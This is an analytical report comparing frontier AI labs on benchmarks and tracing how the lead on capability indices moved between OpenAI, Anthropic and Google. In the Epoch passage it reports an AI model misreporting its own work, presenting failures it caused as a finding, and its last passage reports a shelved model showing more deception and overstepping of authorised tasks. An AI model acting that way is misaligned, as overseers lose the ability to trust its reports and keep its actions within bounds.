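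Labs can also influence the ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) audited a sample of Arena's votes and found that Arena let some developers test many private variants of a model at once without having to publish the results. Meta tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the image leaderboard. The study was led by researchers at Cohere, a smaller lab that competes on the same leaderboard.

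This matters because every rating includes some luck. Suppose a lab submits 27 equally good variants, and chance typically moves each rating by about 10 points in either direction. The highest of the 27 ratings will then be about 20 points too high on average, which is more than half of Astra's lead in web development. *The Leaderboard Illusion* used simulations to show that testing many variants could explain why the top-ranked model changed so quickly. On 4 March 2025, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3 both reached first place.

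Arena replied that it invited all developers to submit more models, and that it was not unfair to one developer if another chose to test more. This answers the charge of favouritism better than the statistical objection. New votes after a release should gradually correct a lucky rating, as long as the lab releases the variant it tested. Meta apparently did not always do this. Forlini (2026) recalls in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that Meta denied having published Llama 4 results from an internal version, and that its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted the company had "fudged" the results. Even an honest lab that tests many variants learns which style voters prefer, and more votes do not correct for that advantage.

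### The length of task a model can complete

METR's time horizon depends much less on taste, because a computer can check whether most of the tasks succeeded. METR first pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Then each AI model attempts each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the last step, which is to fit a logistic curve to the results. In symbols:

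P(success) = σ(β(log₂ H − log₂ t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, H is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a four-hour 50% horizon and its odds of success halve whenever task length doubles. It will complete 50% of four-hour tasks, 33% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon will be one hour.

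Real models' results are less regular than the curve. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and models usually finish several times faster.

Anthropic clearly led this test early in 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists its Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 5.9 hours, with Google's Gemini 3 well below both. But most of that lead came from METR's public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that leaving them out cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, to roughly 7 hours, while other models' horizons stayed about the same. Anthropic's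 lead over GPT-5.2 would then be about 20%. METR attributed the drop to high scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and thought those scores looked legitimate, so the drop doesn't prove that Opus 4.6 had seen the answers.

Changing a test's tasks can change the scores as much as a new model does. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and moved to new testing software. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320, so Anthropic's lead shrank from 109% to 50%. Most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error, which were very wide.

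The more serious problem is that the test has too few long tasks that the best models fail, and without them the curve can't locate a 50% success rate. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) estimates that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 could reliably do all but about a dozen of METR's tasks. The 50% estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but the upper end of its 95% interval was 60 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said that even the expanded set of tasks was nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

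The human completion times for the long tasks that remain informative are uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. By one approach, correcting for errors in the human times would lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Time horizons are therefore a good record of how far models had come by early 2026, but they cannot be used to rank December's models.

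### Paid work

Scores on freelance projects have more room to rise. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 real commissions in fields including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI result with the paid professional's work. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

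When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 0.8% (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 led, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The last three rows below come from the table Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026.

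| Model | Lab | Automation rate | Source of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 1.25% | Center for AI Safety |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 2.1% | Center for AI Safety |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 6.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | about 21% | Anthropic |
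| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | about 21% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 41.3% | Anthropic |

GPT-5.5's 6.3% is 15 of the 240 projects and Opus 4.8's 8.3% is 20, so luck could easily explain the difference. The gap between 21% and 41.3% is about five times its standard error, which is too large for luck to explain. This is the strongest single result in Anthropic's favour, but it comes from Anthropic and predates GPT-6.2 Astra by eight days.

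The setup also differs between models. The Center for AI Safety ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, each company's own coding agent, and added a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. The limit was $50 per project, but $150 for Fable 5, which would otherwise have run out of money before finishing because of its higher prices. This is a reasonable way to find out what each model can do, but a poor way to compare how much they do for the same money.

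The choice of judge matters even more. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it until its ratings of older models matched people's. The automated judge then rated GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, more than twice the rates that human judges gave them. GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this. The automated judge still put the models in nearly the right order, so it is more useful for ranking models than for measuring their ability.

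The freelance projects also show why the index and the time horizon can give different results. Models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They sometimes found it easy to make digital art that had taken people hours, but they couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. The time horizon relies on longer tasks being harder, which is roughly true of programming but not of freelance work in general.

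In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave leading models tasks that its staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied, each meeting 65% of the grading criteria. Epoch would have sent any of that work back if an employee had submitted it. Astra, for example, set the length limit in one experiment so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as an important finding about the models. A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, including the two in its title, and none met the employee standard. The tasks are realistic, but they all come from one small research organisation.

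OpenAI came first on GDPx, a broader test published the same month by the research firm SemiAnalysis. GDPx has 206 very hard tasks in eleven fields that the firm considers most valuable for advanced AI, including chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 16.4% for Fable 5.2 and 10.9% for Google's best model, Gemini 4 Carbon. Astra's lead of 2.9 points over Fable 5.2 equals about six tasks. If all eleven fields count equally, 2.6 of those points come from one field, alignment, in which Astra scored 37.6% and Fable 5.2 scored 9.3%, partly because Astra asked for permission before acting.

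Refusals also complicate the comparison, because safety filters stop some models from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Kan and colleagues therefore made a second ranking that excluded those three fields and gave partial credit in law and finance, and OpenAI was still first. Kan and colleagues consider both rankings defensible, because a refusal makes a model less useful but is little evidence that the model is less capable.

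### Knowledge and guessing

Google's best results are on a test of factual reliability. AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions and lets the model decline to answer. What the company calls the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + declined)

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. In October it had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These gaps are far larger than on most other tests.

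A model can have a lower rate than another and still answer fewer questions correctly. Say two models are each given 100 questions. Model A answers 60 correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines 20, so its rate is 50%. Model B answers 30 correctly and 7 wrongly, and declines 63, so its rate is 10%. B is much better at declining questions it would get wrong, but A answers twice as many correctly. If a wrong answer cancels a right one, A still scores higher, 40 to 23. In a field where one invented fact can do serious damage, B might be the better choice.

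The settings also differed, with GPT-6.2 Astra and Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and Carbon at high effort. Even so, the result matters for proto-AGI because knowing what one doesn't know is part of metacognition, one of the ten faculties on DeepMind's list.

Rates with the same name can measure different things. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% on an internal test. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation had barely any details about the test and omitted even the number of questions. Nobody can sensibly compare that 4.2% with Gemini 4 Argon's 4%.

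### The same model under different conditions

Many models let the user choose how much they reason before answering, and this choice alone can create or remove a lead. Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index in November at its maximum setting, but thezvi points out that at the next setting down it tied with its closest rivals at 62. The result at the maximum setting shows the most the model can do, but the lower setting is more relevant to most users, who pay for every extra step of reasoning.

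The harness can affect a score more than the model does, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. On the same test, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, which also cost about six times as much to run. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 98.2% and 54.9%. A table that mixed the two harnesses could put Sol 28 points ahead of Astra, although Astra scored higher with both.

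OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6.2 Astra with Fable 5.2 shows several of these problems. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra ran at its "xhigh" setting and Fable 5.2 at its maximum. Beating Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting makes Astra's score more impressive, but the cost comparison is less impressive because few people would run Fable 5.2 that way.

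The two scores also covered different tasks: Astra's covered all 122, but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard had dropped nine tasks on which a substitute model took over from Fable. If Fable averaged 50% on its 113 tasks, its score on all 122 would have been between 46.3%, if it failed all nine, and 53.7%, if it did them perfectly. The missing tasks could then have changed Astra's lead considerably without reversing it.

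It is harder to detect when a test's answers have leaked into the training data, and the obvious defence is to keep the tasks private. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated the effect of private tests in a market of six labs, some benchmarks and 51 groups of customers. Private tests narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The simulation can only suggest what to look for in real markets, but its result makes sense because a private test can still reward abilities that users don't need.

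Finally, results can depend on who runs the test and who reports it. Forlini tracked changes to OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra on 3 and 4 September. On FrontierMath's hardest level, Astra's listed score stayed at 97.6%, while the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. Astra's lead doubled from 9.8 points to 19.6 within hours and then settled at 14.6, although neither model had changed. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had corrected the figures to give its best estimates. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic, such as the rise in Fable 5.1's score on a health test from 56.6% to 58.1%.

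A similar discrepancy appears between companies. Journal du Net's September table lists GPT-6 Astra at 64.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work on a computer. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists it at 68.1% on the same version of the test. A lead of two or three points in a launch table is therefore weak evidence unless one tester ran all the models the same way.

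### Coders and scientists

Even a perfectly fair tester would find different leaders in different fields. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, compared 34 models from ten labs on the bug-fixing test SWE-bench Verified and the graduate-level science test GPQA Diamond. Models that did well on one usually did well on the other, with a correlation of 0.72. The best-fitting line was:

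GPQA = 0.513 × SWE-bench + 46.4

Models above this line are relatively stronger at science, and those below it are relatively stronger at coding. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8 on SWE-bench, so the line predicts 87.8 on GPQA. It scored 91.3, about 3.4 points higher before rounding. On average, Google's models were 5.5 points above the line and OpenAI's were 3.1 above it, while Anthropic's were 6.9 below it. This matches the pattern in the ECI's errors.

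These tendencies are fairly loose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 13.1 points below the line, although Opus 4.6, from the same lab and generation, was above it. Running GPT-5.4 with more reasoning shifted its position by 7.8 points, more than Google's average distance from the line. Amin had few models per lab, and most of the scores came from the labs themselves. A model that leans towards coding isn't necessarily a better coder than its rivals, because one with ordinary coding skills and poor science skills would lean the same way.

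Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares the models using Epoch's separate indices for each field. GPT-6 Astra was first overall, with 166 to Fable 5.1's 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics. In software engineering, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. In September, then, the best model for mathematics and the best model for programming came from different companies.

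The results were still mixed in November, when the comparison also included Google's Gemini 4. The first three rows below use figures reported in Hindustan Times from the launch of Fable 5.2 and its sister version Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model but looser safeguards. The last row comes from Kan and colleagues.

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
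| FrontierSWE v2 (software) | **69.9%** (Fable 5.2) | 65.5% (GPT-6 Astra) | 61.2% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 51.4% (Fable 5.2) | 41.4% (GPT-6 Astra) | **53.9%** (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research) | **74.6%** (Mythos 5.2) | 68.1% (GPT-6 Astra) | 64.8% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| GDPx (eleven expert fields) | 16.4% (Fable 5.2) | **19.3%** (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 10.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |

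Google narrowly leads on AutomationBench, even though the test has little to do with the science questions or images on which Gemini models are traditionally strong. The science row also breaks the old pattern, with Anthropic first and Google last. A lab's specialities can change with a single release, so they are a poor basis for predicting who will lead in a year.

### What would justify calling one lab the leader

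"Leads on general capability" is a stronger claim than "has the highest score", and it needs evidence that none of the tests above can supply alone. A reasonable standard would have five parts:

1. **Models.** The comparison covers the strongest model that each lab has released by a given date.
2. **Tester.** An organisation independent of the labs runs every model itself. It fixes the tasks and the scoring in advance and keeps most of the tasks private. People judge any work that a computer cannot reliably check.
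3. **Conditions.** Each model runs in a common harness and in its developer's own, with the same spending limits and also at maximum effort. The same lab comes first each time. The tester reports results with and without refusals.
4. **Breadth.** The tasks cover at least software, mathematics and science, professional projects, images and computer use, and factual reliability. The lab is ahead on average, with a probability of at least 95%, and stays ahead when any one of these fields is left out.
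5. **Repetition.** A second tester with different tasks finds the same leader.

The rule about leaving out a field matters most. It allows a general leader to be second in something, but it rules out a lead that depends on one speciality, such as Opus 4.6's lead on the time horizon. The 95% threshold is a convention, and someone who is only choosing a supplier could accept a much lower one.

No lab met this standard in early December 2026. Fable 5.2 appeared to lead on freelance work and on the Intelligence Index at maximum effort. GPT-6.2 Astra matched it on the ECI, according to thezvi, and beat it on GDPx. Google was ahead on guessing and narrowly ahead on office workflows, but Kan and colleagues found it decisively behind both rivals in almost all the expert fields they tested. The evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI lead as a pair is therefore considerably better than the evidence for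 a single leader.

The Remote Labor Index's own human judges have not yet tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and the best Gemini 4 model with equal budgets. If they did, and Fable 5.2 still completed twice as many projects as the others, Anthropic would have an independently measured lead too large to blame on noise or setup. It would still have to show that the lead extends to mathematics, science and factual reliability.

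## How has the lead moved between labs?

From the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 to mid-November 2026, OpenAI had the highest-scoring released model on the ECI about four-fifths of the time. Google DeepMind was first twice, for a total of 39 days. Few models stayed on top for more than two months, but OpenAI often replaced its own leading model before a rival could. Google DeepMind did better on Artificial Analysis' index, which it led in February 2026 and again in October.

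### The years before a common scale

Google and DeepMind produced several of the field's best-known results in the 2010s. In 2013 DeepMind showed that a single method could learn to play seven Atari games from the screen's pixels, and by 2015 it had extended the method to 49 games. Its Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1 in March 2016. A year later, Google researchers published the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all of today's language models. OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer. GPT-3 (2020) could pick up many language tasks from a few examples in the user's request, and ChatGPT brought this kind of model to the general public in November 2022.

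No shared scale can confirm that DeepMind led until about 2020 and OpenAI afterwards. The ECI can only compare models linked by a chain of shared tests, and no such chain links AlphaGo to GPT-3, because AlphaGo can only produce Go moves and GPT-3 can only produce text. An ECI score for AlphaGo would not mean much anyway, since Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its own field.

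Early language models are easier to compare with one another, but few results connect them to later models because the tests they took soon became too easy. Epoch AI's standard dataset for the index starts in January 2023, and Epoch considers GPT-4 the first true frontier model in it. In two earlier analyses, Epoch extended the index to models from before 2023.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra

The table below groups record-setting models by lab, based on Epoch's September 2026 scores. The sequence starts with GPT-4, and each later model sets a record if it beats every earlier score. Epoch's September data ends with Claude Fable 5, so the rows for later models use newer scores.

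| Lab in first place | From | Until | Days | Record-holders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 29 February 2024 | 352 | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 9 April 2024 | 40 | Claude 3 Opus |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 20 June 2024 | 72 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 200 | o1-mini, o1 |
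| Google DeepMind | 31 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 16 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
| Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 9 June 2026 | 180 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 86 | Claude Fable 5 |
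| OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 67 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic | 9 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, about level | 17 November 2026 | – | – | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra |

GPT-4 led by a wide margin as well as for a long time. PaLM 2-L, the strongest Google model from that spring in the table, scored 11.5 points lower. That gap equals nearly two years of progress at the rate before reasoning models, about 6 points a year. Gemini 1.0 Pro was still 9.3 points behind GPT-4 in December 2023, but by May 2024 Gemini 1.5 Pro was only 1.6 points behind the new leader, GPT-4o.

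On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models. o1-mini, the stronger of the two on the index, scored 136.64, which was 6.6 points above the old record and the biggest jump in the sequence. Twelve days later Google released an updated Gemini 1.5 Pro that scored 132.69, more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and every other model from before September, but less than o1-mini. OpenAI's o1 raised the record by another 6 points in December.

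After losing the lead to o1-mini, Anthropic did not regain it for 635 days, though it was sometimes close. Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex, in February 2026, and scored 1.2 points lower, a gap of about a month of progress. Anthropic retook first place with Fable 5, but customers could not use the model for part of its time in the lead because Anthropic suspended access and later restored it. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in early September, perhaps in time to hold the record for a day or two before GPT-6 Astra came out. This would not change the lab's total.

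### Why models lose the lead faster than labs do

According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 held the lead for roughly a year, still the longest of any model, and o1 is second at a little over three months. Based on the dates in the table above, o1 led for 104 days and o1-mini for 96. The 16 models that took the record after GPT-4 and had lost it by June 2026 held it for a median of 48 days.

These short runs make first place look more open than it was, because a lab keeps the lead when its own new model replaces its old one. Between September 2024 and June 2026 the model holding the record changed twelve times, and in seven of those cases one OpenAI model replaced another. OpenAI led for 596 of the 635 days (94%), even though none of its models held the lead for longer than o1.

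A lab can shorten its own model's lead by releasing a small improvement. GPT-5 led for 61 days before OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, which scored only 0.29 points higher. Without that release, GPT-5 would have led for 103 days, almost exactly as long as o1 did, and OpenAI's position against Google and Anthropic would have been practically the same.

OpenAI's long runs in the lead do not depend on its Pro versions, which use extra computation on each answer. Without them, other OpenAI models take the record on the same dates, and no lab's total changes. In December 2025, for example, the standard GPT-5.2 was still 0.25 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro.

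A lab's lead can also be small at times during a long run in first place. In July 2025, twelve weeks into OpenAI's 216-day run, xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's o3-pro. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, that gap was about 16 days of progress. OpenAI stayed ahead because it released GPT-5 four weeks later, adding 2.5 points to its lead.

### How much the totals depend on the scores

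Epoch refits all the scores together, so the date on which a model took the record can change later. GPT-4's run ends in February 2024 only because Claude 3 Opus scored 0.32 points higher, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. If Claude 3 Opus had scored slightly lower, GPT-4 would have led for 392 days, and OpenAI's first run would have lasted 464 days, until Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024.

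Gemini 3 Pro's 23-day lead depends even more on the edition. In the edition covering models up to December 2025, Epoch AI had Gemini 3 Pro almost two points ahead of GPT-5.2, including its Pro version, so Google still led at the end of the year. OpenAI's launch figures were mixed. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) lists GPT-5.2 at 52.9% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 3 Pro led on Humanity's Last Exam, 37.5% to 34.5%. When results are this uneven, the overall ranking can depend on how much weight each test gets.

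Google has a third lead in the version of Epoch AI's scores that covers models up to May 2026, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.63 and GPT-5.3 Codex scored 155.89. On those scores, Google would have led for 14 days, from 19 February until OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March, splitting OpenAI's 180-day run into runs of 70 and 96 days. By September, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score had dropped to 154.61, and this lead no longer existed.

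Anthropic's return to the top was just as close. In June the news site ProPakistani reported that Epoch had scored Fable 5 at 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 160. GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead in the August edition, and Fable 5 was ahead again in the September one. Whether OpenAI lost the lead in June therefore depends on which edition is used.

The length of a lead also depends on which dates are used. The September table gives 31 March 2025 as the release date of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which makes its lead 16 days, until o3 came out on 16 April. Another edition gives 25 March for the announcement, which makes the lead 22 days, and 9 April for the version that Epoch tested, which makes it 7. OpenAI had shown o3 to the public on 20 December 2024, almost four months before releasing it. Counting o3 from that date would remove Google's lead.

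Even if Gemini 3 Pro had kept the lead until GPT-5.3 Codex came out in February 2026, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had then led for two weeks, Google's total would rise only from 39 days to 109, while OpenAI's would still be over a thousand. The index is much stronger evidence that OpenAI led for most of this period than it is of exactly how long any one run lasted.

### Whether Gemini 4 ever led

GPT-6 Astra led the ECI in September, two points ahead of Fable 5.1. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 later that month and Google released Gemini 4 Carbon in October, but neither model seems to have taken the record. When Epoch scored Fable 5.2 at 174 in November, it gave the previous high as GPT-6 Astra's 169. Astra's score had risen three points since September, perhaps because Epoch had changed its statistical method.

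Fable 5.2's record score of 174 was at the upper edge of what Epoch had expected. The trend line that Epoch fitted in September reached about 168 in the second week of November, with a 90% prediction interval from about 164 to 174, though a change in method makes the comparison rough. Fable 5.2 held a clear lead for eight days. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, as IBTimes UK reported, and Epoch found the two models roughly level. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls Astra the best model in the world for scientists, which is a narrower claim than being the best overall.

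Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on its Intelligence Index in October. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 then overtook it. Google's lead lasted a few weeks at most. It was at least Google's second lead on that index this year, as Gemini 3.1 Pro also ranked first in February, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

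Comparing the two indices over 2026 shows how differently the year can look:

| 2026 | First on the Intelligence Index | First on the ECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early February | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3 Codex |
| Late February | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.3 Codex |
| June | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5, narrowly |
| August | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5, narrowly |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1, then tied with GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
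| Late October | Gemini 4 Carbon | GPT-6 Astra |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Late November | Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort | Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, about level |

The February rows partly reflect how long testing takes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* noted that Artificial Analysis had not yet finished testing GPT-5.3 Codex. Results from the rest of the year are harder to explain by delays. OpenAI led the ECI for most of 2026 but never did better than tie for first place in these snapshots of the Intelligence Index. The mix of tests is again a likely reason, since the Intelligence Index heavily weights coding and office work, where Claude models are strong.

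Google's position was the least stable. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it seventh on 4 September, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok) and the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.AI. Less than two months later, it was first. Artificial Analysis (2026) also reported a small further gain on 18 November with Gemini 4 Neon, which cost about 17% less per task than Carbon. A low rank in one month is poor evidence that a lab can no longer take the lead.

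### Chinese and open-weight models

Every model to lead the ECI since 2023 has come from the United States. In its edition up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average, with the gap ranging from four months to 14. The September 2026 scores allow a similar count for individual models, from the day an American model first reached the same score:

| Chinese model | Released | ECI | First American model to reach that score | Lag |
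| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7 May 2024 | 124.59 | GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | 13.8 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.72 | o1, 17 December 2024 | 1.1 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | 6 November 2025 | 146.11 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 6.7 months |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 16 July 2026 | 157.33 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 4.4 months |

DeepSeek-R1's lag of about a month is well below the four-month minimum that Epoch reported, probably because of another refit. If the earlier edition scored one of OpenAI's September 2024 models slightly above R1, the lag in that edition would have been a little over four months. R1 closed much of the gap, coming within 3 points of o1, or about two and a half months of progress. But the gap had widened again by the autumn, because the leading American labs kept releasing better models and DeepSeek's next few releases improved more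 slowly.

The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, so the gap between China and the United States is now largely the same as the gap between open and closed models. In early 2026 the gap was four months and 8 points on average, which Epoch compared to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 then narrowed the gap in points but not in months. It scored 5.2 points below Fable 5, which converts to 4.4 months. In September, Artificial Analysis named Kimi K3 one of the two leading open-weight models, along with Z.AI's GLM-5.3.

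Kimi K3 also scored 0.2 points more than Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google's best model in Epoch's September table. That difference is too small to matter on its own and could come from tuning for benchmarks. Still, anyone who could download and run Kimi K3 had a model about as capable, by this measure, as any Google had released. Within two months, Gemini 4 had surpassed Kimi K3 on the same measure.

### Meta's fall and partial return

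Meta was once close to leading with open weights. Its Llama 3.1-405B, from July 2024, scored only a point less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had reached that level just 33 days earlier. The table shows how far Meta was from the leading model of the day at each major release:

| Meta model | Released | ECI | Points behind the leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 113.57 | 12.6 |
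| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 122.56 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 128.97 | 1.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 133.03 | 11.6 |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | 152.56 | 6.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 155.16 | 7.3 |

Meta's models improved, but more slowly than the best models. Llama 4 Maverick scored 4 points more than Llama 3.1-405B, while the best score rose by almost 15 over the same nine months, mainly thanks to reasoning models. Meta then released nothing stronger for a year. In early April 2026, its best model still scored lower than o1-mini had almost 19 months earlier.

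Meta cut that calendar lag to less than five months with a single release, Muse Spark. It has since kept up with the leaders but not caught them. Artificial Analysis ranked Meta third among the labs in early September, and later that month Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48 on the Intelligence Index, five points behind the two joint leaders. In November, on a newer version of the index, Meta's Muse Wonder was 21 points behind Fable 5.2. The two versions use different tests, and the November result does not include the stronger Muse Wonder Full, but the gap is large for a lab that had ranked third two months earlier.

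## How much do unreleased models change the ranking?

Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis can only score models that companies let outsiders use. A lab has a public lead if its best released model is ahead of everyone else's, and an internal lead if its best model is ahead when unreleased models count too. The two can differ because companies consider safety, cost and business as well as capability when deciding what to release. Unreleased models seem to be a few weeks to several months ahead of released ones. This is more than the current gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could easily change their order. Outsiders have very little evidence about Google's unreleased models.

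### Withheld and shelved models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, gave it only to selected organisations to use in securing their software. Kai Williams's article *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, reposted by Fred Talks (2026), discusses the decision. Most customers had to wait until 9 June for Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards.

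On the ECI, Anthropic's summer 2026 lead starts on Fable 5's release date. If Mythos Preview was about as capable, Anthropic had a model of that strength about two months earlier. Its staff had Mythos Preview even before that, since a chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks internal access to the model separately from its release. This doesn't prove that Anthropic was ahead in April. Todd says in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos on the existing trend of the public ECI, so it was probably an ordinary step forward in general capability. OpenAI may also have had its next model ready by then, and counting only one lab's unreleased models would be as misleading as counting neither's.

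In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The problems reportedly included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra therefore continued to represent OpenAI in the rankings even though the company had trained a successor.

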